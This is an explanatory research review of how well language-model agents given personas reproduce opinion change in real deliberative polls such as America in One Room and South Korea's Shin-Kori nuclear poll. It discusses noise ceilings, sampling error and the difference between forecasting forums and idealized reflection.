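# Validating simulated deliberators against real deliberative forums

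## What are simulated deliberators, and what are they meant to stand in for?

A simulated deliberator is a language-model agent instructed to discuss an issue, reasoning and answering as a particular person or kind of person. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and an agent is a language model that works through a task over several steps. Researchers have a group of these agents discuss an issue, survey them before and after, and treat the result as an estimate of what people would have concluded.

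Simulated deliberators can stand in for different people under different conditions. Usually the target is a deliberative forum, a structured event in which selected citizens learn about an issue, discuss it and give their views. A far more ambitious target is idealized reflection, the thinking people would do if they had much more time and knowledge than any real group and made far fewer errors. Evidence that a simulation matches a forum may be only weak evidence that it matches idealized reflection.

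### What happens in a real forum

The two main kinds of forum are deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run more than 150 of them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the procedure. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens on a list of policy proposals, then give them briefing materials that the organizers have vetted for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organizers then repeat the same survey. Four large American polls held between 2019 and 2023 each had between 393 and 962 participants and covered subjects such as ranked-choice voting, emission targets and chatbot behavior.

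The main result of a deliberative poll is the difference between its two surveys. Fishkin wanted to find out what the whole public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. The poll is therefore already a stand-in, because it uses a few hundred people who did the reading to represent a public of millions.

Like a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly selects its members by lot and gives them information and guided discussion, but it usually lasts longer and ends in recommendations that the members agree on. The Oregon Citizens' Assembly on COVID-19 Recovery, for example, met in July and August 2020 to advise the state legislature. A simulated poll can aim to match the real poll's two numbers for each question, one from before deliberation and one from after, but an assembly produces a document, so somebody has to judge whether the simulated document recommends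 the same things.

### What happens in a simulation

The usual simulation follows the steps of the poll. The researcher writes a persona for each agent, a description that may contain demographics, past survey answers or a life story. The agent answers the survey in that character and receives the briefing. Discussion then runs in rounds. On each agent's turn, the program sends the model the persona, the briefing and the transcript so far, then adds the model's reply to the transcript. After the last round, every agent answers the survey again.

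An agent in this set-up has no memory apart from that text. The agents often all run on the same underlying model, in which case they differ only in their personas, their speaking order and the randomness in how the model generates words.

Simulations match the human procedure less closely than the list of steps suggests. People drawn at random bring all their opinions, habits and quirks, whereas the builder of a simulation has to decide what goes into each persona, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training text. The session with competing experts has no obvious counterpart unless another agent plays the expert, which may introduce factual errors.

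A simpler variant uses a single chatbot instead of separate agents. The operator asks the chatbot for ten personas, asks which perspectives are missing, and splits the revised ten into two groups. The chatbot then writes each group's conversation as a script, which covers the values at stake, then the policy options, then their advantages and disadvantages, and ends with a ranking by each character. The transcripts contain few of the false starts and digressions found in real group discussions. Because one model writes every part, nothing keeps one character's knowledge separate from another's.

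### Who wants simulated deliberation, and for what

Scholars of deliberative democracy who advocate simulation mostly present it as a complement to human forums. A trainee moderator could interrupt a simulated discussion and see how the participants respond. A health official facing a new epidemic could get a draft of the likely disagreements within minutes and show it to the affected communities while there was still time to change the plan. Researchers could test variations in forum design that would cost too much to test on people. These advocates want decisions to stay with citizens and their representatives, partly because taking part in a forum tends to raise people's knowledge and political trust, which a discussion among machines does not do. However, they also suggest simulations for local governments and universities that cannot afford a real forum, and in those cases the simulation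 would be a substitute.

In a more technical proposal from Google DeepMind, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for particular individuals at one step of a group decision. They wanted to test and refine decision procedures cheaply before using them on people, and they reject using such models to replace human accountability.

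Their first question was what makes a good stand-in. One answer is that the model should give the same reply as the person in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues consider this both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because many features of a reply, such as its style, may have no effect on the group's decision. It is too lax as a test because replies feed into later steps, where small errors can compound. They therefore compare outcomes:

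$$D(\pi^*, \tilde{\pi}) = \max_{\tau,\,Q} \; L\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\tau}[Q(\omega)],\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi},\tau}[Q(\omega)]\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the behavior of the real participants, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the behavior of the group after models have replaced some or all of them. The decision procedure is $\tau$, the final outcome is $\omega$, and $Q$ is a set of scores for how good that outcome is for each participant. $L$ measures the gap between the two groups' average scores. $D$ is the maximum of this gap over procedures and scorings, so a smaller $D$ means the models are better stand-ins.

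The experiment used records of 1,662 sessions in which 2,290 people in the United Kingdom took part in groups of three to five. In each session, the participants wrote opinions on a political question, a mediating language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants wrote critiques of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The digital representatives wrote only the critiques. Jarrett and colleagues trained them on four fifths of the sessions and tested them on the rest, which involved people and questions not in the training data. When models without this extra training wrote the critiques, the predicted approval of the final statement fell significantly. With the trained models, it fell little or not at all.

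That is a real success for the method, though the models (versions of Chinchilla, from 2022) are now very old. A second measure, in which another language model compared the final statements, shows how an outcome test can make a poor stand-in look better than it is. Replacing one participant with the weakest model produced a gap of only 13% to the best attainable score, compared with 30% when the whole group was replaced. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the mediator, which tended to disregard outlying critiques. If a procedure ignores unusual contributions, a bad imitation of one person will barely change the result.

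The participants in these sessions also never saw each other's opinions or critiques. They influenced one another only through the mediator's drafts, so the experiment does not test whether a model can imitate someone in open discussion. The approval scores came from a model trained to predict how much each person would agree with a statement, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be stronger evidence.

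### Matching opinions and matching changes of opinion

The worry about compounding errors is one reason to distinguish static from dynamic fidelity throughout the study of simulated deliberators. Static fidelity is how closely simulated opinions match human opinions at one moment, while dynamic fidelity is how closely simulated changes of opinion match human changes after the same information or discussion.

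A simulator, meaning the model together with its prompts and procedure, can come close to people's opinions without reproducing how deliberation changes them, or the reverse. Suppose that support for a proposal among human participants rises from 60% to 66% over a deliberative poll. A simulator that starts at 60% and stays there ends within six points of the human result but captures none of the effect of deliberation. Another that starts at 45% and ends at 51% is 15 points too low both times but gets the change exactly right. The second is probably more useful to somebody planning a forum, since an ordinary survey can supply the starting point cheaply, but nobody knows the change in advance.

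Averages can mislead here too. If a hundred people move toward a proposal and a hundred move away from it, the net change is zero, and a simulation in which nobody moves would match it. A good test of dynamic fidelity has to check who moved and in which direction, as well as the net change. Researchers have begun to compare simulations with real polls in this way.

### The more ambitious target

The idea that important decisions should follow what people would conclude after far more thought predates today's language models. It has three well-known versions.

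*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should be built to start from humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on the extrapolated wishes of many individuals to the extent that those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include discussion, rather than work out what each person would become in isolation, because people form their values partly through one another.

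Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make an idea of this kind precise. Indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work the goal out, instead of writing the goal down. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, for example, defines the value of a possible world as how good one would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". Christiano's process starts with an emulation, a computer model of a particular human brain, in a hypothetical environment with unlimited computing power. The AI adopts whatever values the emulated person eventually settles on. In the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that announced the essay, Christiano expected that person to begin by creating a pleasant place to work and perhaps a community of colleagues, made from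 copies of themselves or emulations of other people. Christiano regarded the scheme as a first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but not as an adequate solution to controlling AI.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted the "long reflection". Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, describes a time when humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe and can "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early interviews in which MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, and on another occasion spoke of a million years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one proposal among several; Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses "viatopia" to mean any state of society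 that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be.

These proposals differ over who does the thinking. In Yudkowsky's, an AI predicts the result. In Christiano's, an emulated person produces it, inside a computation that the AI might reason about without ever running. In the long reflection, living people do the thinking. MacAskill would let AI systems supply arguments, but called it reckless to tell them to find out what is right and then do it. A simulation could at most forecast the long reflection, and acting on the forecast would mean skipping the process that Ord and MacAskill value.

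None of the three proposed a panel of chatbots with personas. But a simulator can produce the thousandth round of a discussion as easily as the first, and its agents can take in more briefing material than any citizen would read. So it is natural to ask whether a panel that reproduces a weekend of human discussion could be run for longer.

### Two claims that need different evidence

Someone who reports the result of a simulated deliberation may be claiming that it predicts what a real forum would conclude, or that it shows what people would conclude under idealized reflection. Psychologists and other social scientists have two concepts that help distinguish these claims.

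Criterion validity is agreement with a measure that people already trust. A cheap blood-pressure cuff has it if its readings match those of a good clinical instrument. Construct validity is evidence that an instrument measures what it is intended to measure, and it matters most where no trusted measure exists. No instrument gives the true amount of a person's anxiety, so the makers of an anxiety questionnaire check whether its scores behave as a theory of anxiety predicts, such as by rising before an exam and staying the same when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

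The claim about real forums can have criterion validity, because researchers can run the simulation on the same questions as a real forum and compare the results. But a simulation that matches a forum in one respect may not match it in another. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk with chatbots, most of them about proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. The participants were real people, but the findings illustrate a problem that applies to simulated deliberators too. Across the proposals, the average shifts of opinion after the chatbot conversations correlated with the shifts in the polls. However, participants' opinions moved closer together in the polls and slightly further apart after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a match in opinion change does not show that the same mechanism produced it.

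The claim about idealized reflection cannot be checked against a trusted measure, because nobody has a record of what ten billion people concluded after 10,000 years of debate. A forum's result cannot serve as that measure, since it records what people thought after hours or days, and there are reasons to doubt that a good model of ideal reflection should reproduce it.

Asking people whether they accept the simulated conclusion can check only some conclusions. Yudkowsky graded extrapolations by their "distance" from the present self. At short distance, a person would readily agree once somebody explained the conclusion. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, so checking takes a great deal of effort. At long distance, they would find the conclusion incomprehensible, so asking them can't check it. Thousands of years of thought might well lead to conclusions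 of this last kind.

Establishing construct validity requires a theory of how idealized reflection would behave, and existing proposals supply only part of one. One open question is whether people would end up agreeing. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge if there is a correct moral view, and would take a failure to converge as a reason to doubt that there is one. Yudkowsky allowed that extrapolated wishes might be too chaotic to act on, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Neither gives a way to tell whether a simulated panel that reaches consensus after five hundred rounds has reached the conclusion people would reach, or has drifted there because of how language models produce text.

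## How precise and repeatable is the result of a real forum?

Researchers can check a simulation against a forum only as precisely as they know the forum's result. If the organizers had drawn a different few hundred people, or put the same people into different groups, they would have got somewhat different numbers. A simulation that misses the published figure by less than that difference has not clearly failed. Standard statistics can estimate the variation that comes from drawing different people. There is much less evidence on how much the results would differ between one weekend of discussion and another on the same question.

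### America in One Room

America in One Room was a national deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, and researchers have since tried to reproduce it with language models. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its standing panel, which is designed to represent the country, and that all but three stayed to the end. NORC also recruited a control group of 844 from the same panel, who answered essentially the same questionnaire over about the same period but received no briefing and joined no discussion.

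The participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Each stayed with the same group of about 13 people all weekend, and the groups alternated between discussions and sessions where experts answered their questions. Before and after the weekend, everyone rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

Some of the shifts were large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized because many members of the two parties had started at opposite ends of the scale. On 22 of the 26, the average Democrat and the average Republican ended closer together. Members of each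 party also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale, while the control group hardly moved on either measure.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). These are the participants' averages:

| Issue area | Before | After | Ten months later | Shift over the weekend (standard error) |
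|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | −1.17 (0.076) |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | −0.13 (0.067) |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | +0.53 (0.069) |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | −0.23 (0.075) |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | −1.00 (0.092) |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | −0.27 (0.047) |

The overall shift of −0.27 combines a move to the right on the economy with moves to the left in every other area. A different mix of questions would have produced a different total, and a simulator could reproduce the total while getting every area wrong. The shift on the environment, −0.13, is less certain than the others. Fishkin and colleagues describe all five shifts as significant at the 1% level, but this one is slightly less than twice its standard error, which is borderline even at the 5% level.

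By July 2020, ten months later, only about a third of the overall shift remained. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group over the same period, there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy opinions. The warmer feelings toward the other party had also largely faded.

The surveys a year after the event asked about voting but did not repeat the policy questions. Participants preferred Biden to Trump by 28 percentage points, against 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and became more confident in their political opinions. That may well explain part of the gap, but the two groups also differed from the start. The control group began 0.33 points more conservative than the participants, a gap larger than the weekend's shift, and its share of people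 with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher. Fishkin and colleagues show that dropout did not create the difference. They also fitted a model to the control group's initial characteristics and found that it underpredicted support for Biden among participants with middling policy scores. So the weekend probably had some effect on voting, though a smaller one than the raw comparison suggests.

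Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading of policy opinions does not undermine a deliberative poll, because its purpose is to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. On that view, a simulator should be compared with the survey at the end of the weekend, even though the opinions recorded then had mostly reverted by the following summer.

### What changes people's minds

Participants in a deliberative poll read a briefing, talk to strangers, hear experts and spend a weekend away from the people they usually see. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, tried to separate some of these influences with an experiment inside a poll in New Haven, Connecticut. All 133 participants received briefings on two local issues, an airport expansion and a plan to share property tax revenue from new commercial developments. Half deliberated about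 the airport first and half about the tax plan, and everyone answered a survey after the first session.

According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, people who had deliberated about revenue sharing changed their opinions dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it did not change theirs at all, so the briefing alone apparently had no effect. Deliberation had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation matters more for less prominent issues. In the preceding year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

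That explanation fits America in One Room poorly, because opinions moved most on immigration, one of the most prominent political issues of 2019. The two results could both be explained if people change their minds when they first meet opposing arguments. The New Haven coverage had included the full range of common views on the airport, whereas Fishkin and colleagues think American partisans had mostly heard one side on national issues. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The New Haven sessions also combined group discussion with questions to experts, so the experiment can't show whether fellow citizens or experts persuaded the participants.

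The result also depends on who is in each group and how the group is run. *Awareness of opinion change* (Himmelroos and Christensen, 2024) cites one experiment in which people in groups with mixed opinions changed their minds more than people in like-minded groups, and another in which facilitation reduced polarization. The paper's own study of two Finnish forums, with 135 and 207 participants, found that people were mostly unaware of having changed their opinions unless the change was drastic, such as switching sides. Asking participants whether they changed their minds is therefore a poor substitute for surveying them before and after the forum.

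What people happen to say in a group also seems to affect the group's final opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 6,232 statements from 116 online groups in a 2021 poll, from 0 (opposes the proposal) to 2 (supports it). When a group's statements averaged half a point higher, its average opinion rose by about 0.8 points more on the 0–10 scale. The association was stronger where speakers backed their views with examples, and it still held, though more weakly, among participants who said nothing about that proposal. New arguments made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and a group that already liked a proposal after reading the briefing would both praise it and rate it higher. If the discussion is even partly responsible, each group's result depends on who happened to speak.

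### Variation between groups and within them

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, measured how groups changed in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They wanted to know whether members converge on one opinion (homogenization), move further toward the extreme they already leaned to (polarization), or move toward the opinions of the men, the better educated and the better off (domination). With opinions rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their measure of homogenization is

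$$H_{gj} = s_{gj1} - s_{gj2}$$

where $s_{gj1}$ and $s_{gj2}$ are the standard deviations of opinion in group $g$ on issue $j$ before and after deliberation. A positive $H$ means the group converged.

$H$ averaged 0.013, or about an eighth of a point on a 0–10 scale, and was positive in about 60% of cases. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45% of cases, slightly less often than expected by chance, and average domination was also close to zero. Human groups in deliberative polls evidently converge very little. This matters for judging over-convergence, the tendency of simulated groups to end in more agreement than the human groups they copy.

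People changed their opinions despite the near-zero averages. The typical individual change was 0.203 on the 0–1 scale, while the typical change in a group's average was 0.092, so more than half of the individual movement canceled out.

Luskin and colleagues take the absence of a strong pattern as a sign that participants were weighing arguments instead of yielding to social pressure. This reading assumes, as they acknowledge, that the forces pushing opinions apart in ordinary life are about as strong as those holding them together. The result is also specific to deliberative polls, which ask for no joint decision and discourage shows of hands. Luskin and colleagues expect more convergence in forums that seek consensus, so a citizens' assembly needs its own benchmark.

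Goyal and colleagues measured whether people's ratings changed order between surveys, another kind of movement that averages don't show. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of people to see whether the one who rated a proposal higher in the first survey still rated it higher in the second. A $\tau$ of 1 means every pair kept its order, and 0 means as many pairs reversed as kept it. The data came from two large online polls about the metaverse and generative AI, run with Meta in 2022 and 2023.

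In the 2022 poll, the median $\tau$ across 71 questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. In 2023 the figures were 0.327 and 0.385. Deliberation reshuffled opinions, with a lower $\tau$ for participants than for the control group on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022. But $\tau$ was low even in the control group, whose members had only answered the same survey twice. Their 2022 median of 0.296 means that a pair kept its order only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Deliberation lowered this to about 62%.

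Repeating the survey also reduced disagreement, even without discussion. In 2022, the variance of the control group's opinions rose on only 2 of the 71 questions, compared with 28 for participants. Counting every fall in variance as an effect of deliberation would therefore be a mistake.

### Would a second panel give the same answer?

Suppose a poll finds an average shift of −0.21 on a 0–10 scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to −0.09. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error is 0.12 / 1.96, or about 0.06. Now suppose the organizers draw a second panel of the same size and repeat the event exactly. The second result has its own sampling error, so the difference between the two results has a standard error of

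$$\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.06^2} \approx 0.085$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.17. The second panel could plausibly show anything from about −0.38 to −0.04.

The same calculation for America in One Room gives a range of −0.40 to −0.14 for the overall shift and −1.38 to −0.96 for immigration. For the environment it gives −0.32 to +0.06, so a second panel might well have shown no movement.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The standard errors come from tests that treat each person's change as independent, although the participants spent a weekend talking in groups. If members of the same group tend to change in similar ways, 500 participants provide less information than 500 independent observations would. The usual correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the group size and $\rho$ is the correlation between the changes of two members of the same group. With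 13 people per group and an illustrative correlation of 0.05, the variance rises by 60% and the standard error by about a quarter.

No such correction can account for what all the groups had in common. Everyone in Dallas read the same briefing, heard the same experts and followed the same week's news. Different experts might have shifted opinions across the whole sample, and researchers would have to run the forum again to estimate by how much.

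Close repeats are rare. Among the polls that Luskin and colleagues pooled, three from 1996 asked about future energy needs, with 216 to 232 participants each, but they drew on the customers of different American electricity companies. Two from 2003 covered American foreign policy, one in person with 340 people and one online with 245. Luskin and colleagues report that homogenization, polarization and domination were much the same online and in person, but they do not compare how far opinion moved in each poll. America in One Room has a successor, but it was not a repeat either, because it dealt only with climate change and an automated moderator ran the discussions online. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* that it had nearly 1,000 participants in 104 groups.

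### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best match a simulation could be expected to reach, given how much the human result would vary if repeated. Joon Sung Park and colleagues introduced the idea to the study of simulated people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts as personas. The model then answered as each person on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. The people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

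Park and colleagues found that simulated people gave the same answers as their real counterparts about 69% of the time. The real people repeated their own answers only about 81% of the time. To account for this, the researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported a normalized accuracy of 0.85.

This correction is sensible, but a person's consistency is not strictly a ceiling on a simulator's accuracy. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, their answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simulator that always gives the usual answer will be right 90% of the time and score about 1.1 (0.9 / 0.82). So a score of 1 does not mean that the simulator has captured everything predictable about a person.

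The reshuffling that Goyal and colleagues later found in their control groups suggests that people are much less consistent on the questions put to forums. They measured rank order on an 11-point scale, so their result can't be compared directly with Park's 81%, but people probably do give less stable answers to unfamiliar questions about the metaverse than to a general social survey.

Park and colleagues tested static fidelity, the match to opinions at one moment. Changes in an individual's opinions are harder to predict because they include the noise of two surveys. Goyal and colleagues measured the correlation between people's initial ratings and how far those ratings later fell. It would be 0.71 if everyone answered at random both times, and it was 0.58 in the 2022 control group and 0.59 among people who had deliberated. Much of what looks like individual change of opinion would therefore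 have appeared without a forum, and no simulator should be expected to predict the random part of it.

Most of this individual noise cancels out in the average shift of a whole panel, where the relevant ceiling is the agreement between two panels. In the example above, a simulated shift of −0.05 falls inside the range for a second human panel, even though it is less than a quarter of the measured effect. A simulator can easily pass a benchmark this imprecise, and its builder learns little from the result, so small shifts like the one on the environment make poor tests.

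The large shifts are much easier to distinguish from sampling error. In America in One Room, immigration and the economy moved in opposite directions, ending 1.7 points apart, many times either standard error. Sampling error therefore wouldn't explain a simulator's failure to reproduce that pattern. We still don't know whether different experts or briefings could have produced a different one. Until organizers repeat a forum on the same questions, any estimate of the noise ceiling for a whole event will depend on an assumption about this.

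## Do simulated panels change their minds as real deliberative polls did?

Two 2026 studies ran language models through versions of real deliberative polls, and in both the simulated opinions moved differently from the human ones. One rebuilt a South Korean poll on nuclear power, and all six models ended with a majority on the opposite side from the human participants. The other gave American personas the briefing from America in One Room, and none of the five models reproduced the participants' modest fall in hostility toward the other party. But some of the figures behind these results are weaker than they look, and neither study gave its agents anything close to what the human participants received.

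### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, suspended construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete. After protests, his government set up a committee to run a deliberative poll on whether to finish them.

Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, describes the process. The committee surveyed 20,000 people and drew a panel of 500 from those willing to take part, balancing it by sex, age and initial opinion. The members studied at home for about a month. They had 11 video lectures, a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter by each side, and experts who answered their questions. In October, 471 of them met for three days. Each of the four sessions had presentations by both sides, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions to the experts. Many members thought the hour was too short, especially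 since groups spent much of it agreeing on which questions to ask.

The committee surveyed opinion four times. *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation* (Kim and Bae, 2021) dates the first survey to late August through early September, the second to an orientation day, and the third and fourth to the October meeting. The third came at the start of that meeting, so it shows what members thought after studying but before most of the discussion. In the final vote, 59.5% favored resuming construction and 40.5% favored halting it permanently, and Moon accepted the result.

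### Rebuilding the panel with agents

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) could build unusually realistic personas for this poll because the committee had released individual records from its first survey. For each of six models, they created 498 agents from these records, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each persona included the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors.

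Each agent said which side it was closer to, read a short summary of each side's case, and answered again. The agents then debated in 83 groups of six. Every agent could see the whole transcript, spoke once per round for three rounds, and answered the same question after each round.

The main measure is the resume share, the percentage choosing "resume" among those who chose a side. The last two columns below come from a version of the question that let agents reserve judgment, as the human panel could.

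| | Resume share at first (%) | After the materials (%) | After discussion (%) | Undecided at first (%) | Undecided at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 37 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 46 | 27 |
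| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 31 | 7 |

The models differed from one another more than from the panel. With the same 498 profiles, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across models. Only Claude-Haiku-5.5 started within about six points of the panel, a gap that sampling error could explain.

After the materials, the human share rose by 2.3 points. Five of the six simulated shares fell, and Qwen-3.8-flash's fell by almost 28 points. That drop brought Qwen within about two points of the human share, so comparing only the levels at this stage would have made it look like the best simulator of the six.

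In the discussion stage, the human share moved by 0.1 points, while the simulated shares moved by between 2.2 and about 18 points. A prediction of no change would have been more accurate than every model. The models' final shares differed from the human panel's by between 10 and 29 points, and all six models produced a final majority for halting construction.

Not all six clearly got the effect of discussion wrong. GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude-Haiku-5.5 moved by only two to three and a half points, which is within about two standard errors of zero if each agent counts as an independent observation. Their large final errors were already present before the discussion. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were close to the panel after reading the materials, but the debate moved them away from it.

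All six models named the right outcome when Jang and colleagues asked them directly what the panel had recommended, so ignorance of the result does not explain the failure. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the real result. In another run, the researchers told each agent which side its real counterpart had taken in the first survey. The final shares rose to between 43% and 54%, mostly because agents took that side. Using the panel's initial 57.0% as the forecast would still have been more accurate than any of the models.

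### Did the personas hold the right opinions to begin with?

The Shin-Kori agents mostly reproduced which groups were more supportive than others. Jang and colleagues compared pairs of groups, defined by sex, age, region or party, whose real support differed by more than five points. Depending on the model, the agents ranked the two groups correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They were much less accurate about each group's level of support, with average errors of 10 to 32 points.

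A separate test in the same study went worse. The researchers took 640 synthetic Korean personas from a published collection, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked them eight policy questions from two national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the human percentages by an average of 31 points, and those from the other five models by 23 to 31. On many questions, the personas were nearly unanimous. For instance, all of the GPT-6-sol personas preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of the people surveyed.

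GPT-6-sol's personas did no better than chance at reproducing the differences between groups. They matched the direction of the human difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. They also varied far too little within groups. With the original questionnaires, two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

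Giving the agents four demographic facts cut the average gap from 41 points to 30, but adding a full life story did not reduce it further (31 points). Unlike these personas, the Shin-Kori profiles named each person's party, which may be why the Shin-Kori agents ordered the groups so much better. Another possible reason is that nuclear power divided Koreans along more predictable lines than questions such as whether to give parents tax breaks or cash.

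### What the resume share leaves out

The chair of the Shin-Kori committee said that members had become more and more convinced that construction should resume, and that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). In the table, however, the share in favor of resuming rose by only about two points over the whole process.

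The two accounts are compatible because the share excludes undecided panelists, who made up 35.8% of the panel in the first survey. In that survey, about 37% of the whole panel wanted to resume construction and 28% wanted to halt it. By the end, only 3.3% were undecided, and support for resuming had grown by about 20 points to about 57%, while about 39% wanted to halt construction.

Much of this growth took place at the three-day meeting. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports about 130 undecided members in the third survey and about 13 in the fourth. Combining those counts with the resume shares suggests that support for resuming rose from roughly 43% of the panel to 57% during the meeting, and support for halting from roughly 29% to 39%. Both sides grew by about a third, so the resume share barely changed.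 These are net changes, and some members may also have switched sides in both directions.

So "no change" forecasts the resume share well but misses that about a quarter of the members made up their minds in those three days. The number of undecided agents also fell in all six models, a similarity that the main measure does not capture.

The models' full three-way results still don't match the panel's. Jang and colleagues measure the gap by total variation distance, the fraction of answers that would have to change for one set of percentages to match the other. After the debate, the models were between 0.13 and 0.29 from the panel, while two random samples with the same underlying opinions would differ by about 0.03.

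On this measure, a forecast of no change during the meeting would have scored somewhat over 0.2, which is worse than the best model. But a simple rule based only on the first survey would have done better than every model. Assuming that everyone undecided would eventually choose a side, and would split as the others had, gives a forecast of 57% for resuming and 43% for halting, less than 0.04 from the result. A successful rule is easy to pick in hindsight, but this one requires no language model, and a simulator that can't beat it has not yet added anything to the initial survey.

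The starting shares are also not directly comparable, because every agent had to choose a side in the main survey, whereas people could decline. Over a third of the agents were modeled on respondents who had no preference yet, and nobody knows which way those respondents would have leaned if the committee had pressed them.

Small differences in the human figure matter much less, because a model that is ten or more points away would be wrong whichever figure is used. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, list 275 final votes for resuming and 196 for halting, or 58.4% for resuming. The committee's 59.5% probably reflects weighting to match the population, and the 59.2% in the table comes from the question that still allowed members to reserve judgment.

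Why the agents leaned toward halting is less clear. In *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, Isozaki (2018) points out that the panel put safety first and that most members wanted the country to use less nuclear power. Isozaki infers that they chose to finish the two reactors because a quick switch to renewable energy looked impractical. The agents may have missed this distinction by treating worry about nuclear power as a reason to halt every reactor, but the simulation could not show this because its questions covered only the two reactors.

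### Giving America in One Room's briefing to personas

Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran a narrower test in *Before You Poll with LLMs*. They wrote a persona for each of the 526 participants in America in One Room from 13 characteristics, including party, age, race, education and income. A model answered a survey question as each persona on a scale from 0 to 10. It then answered the question again after being given balanced briefing material, without seeing its earlier answer. The main test did not include any discussion.

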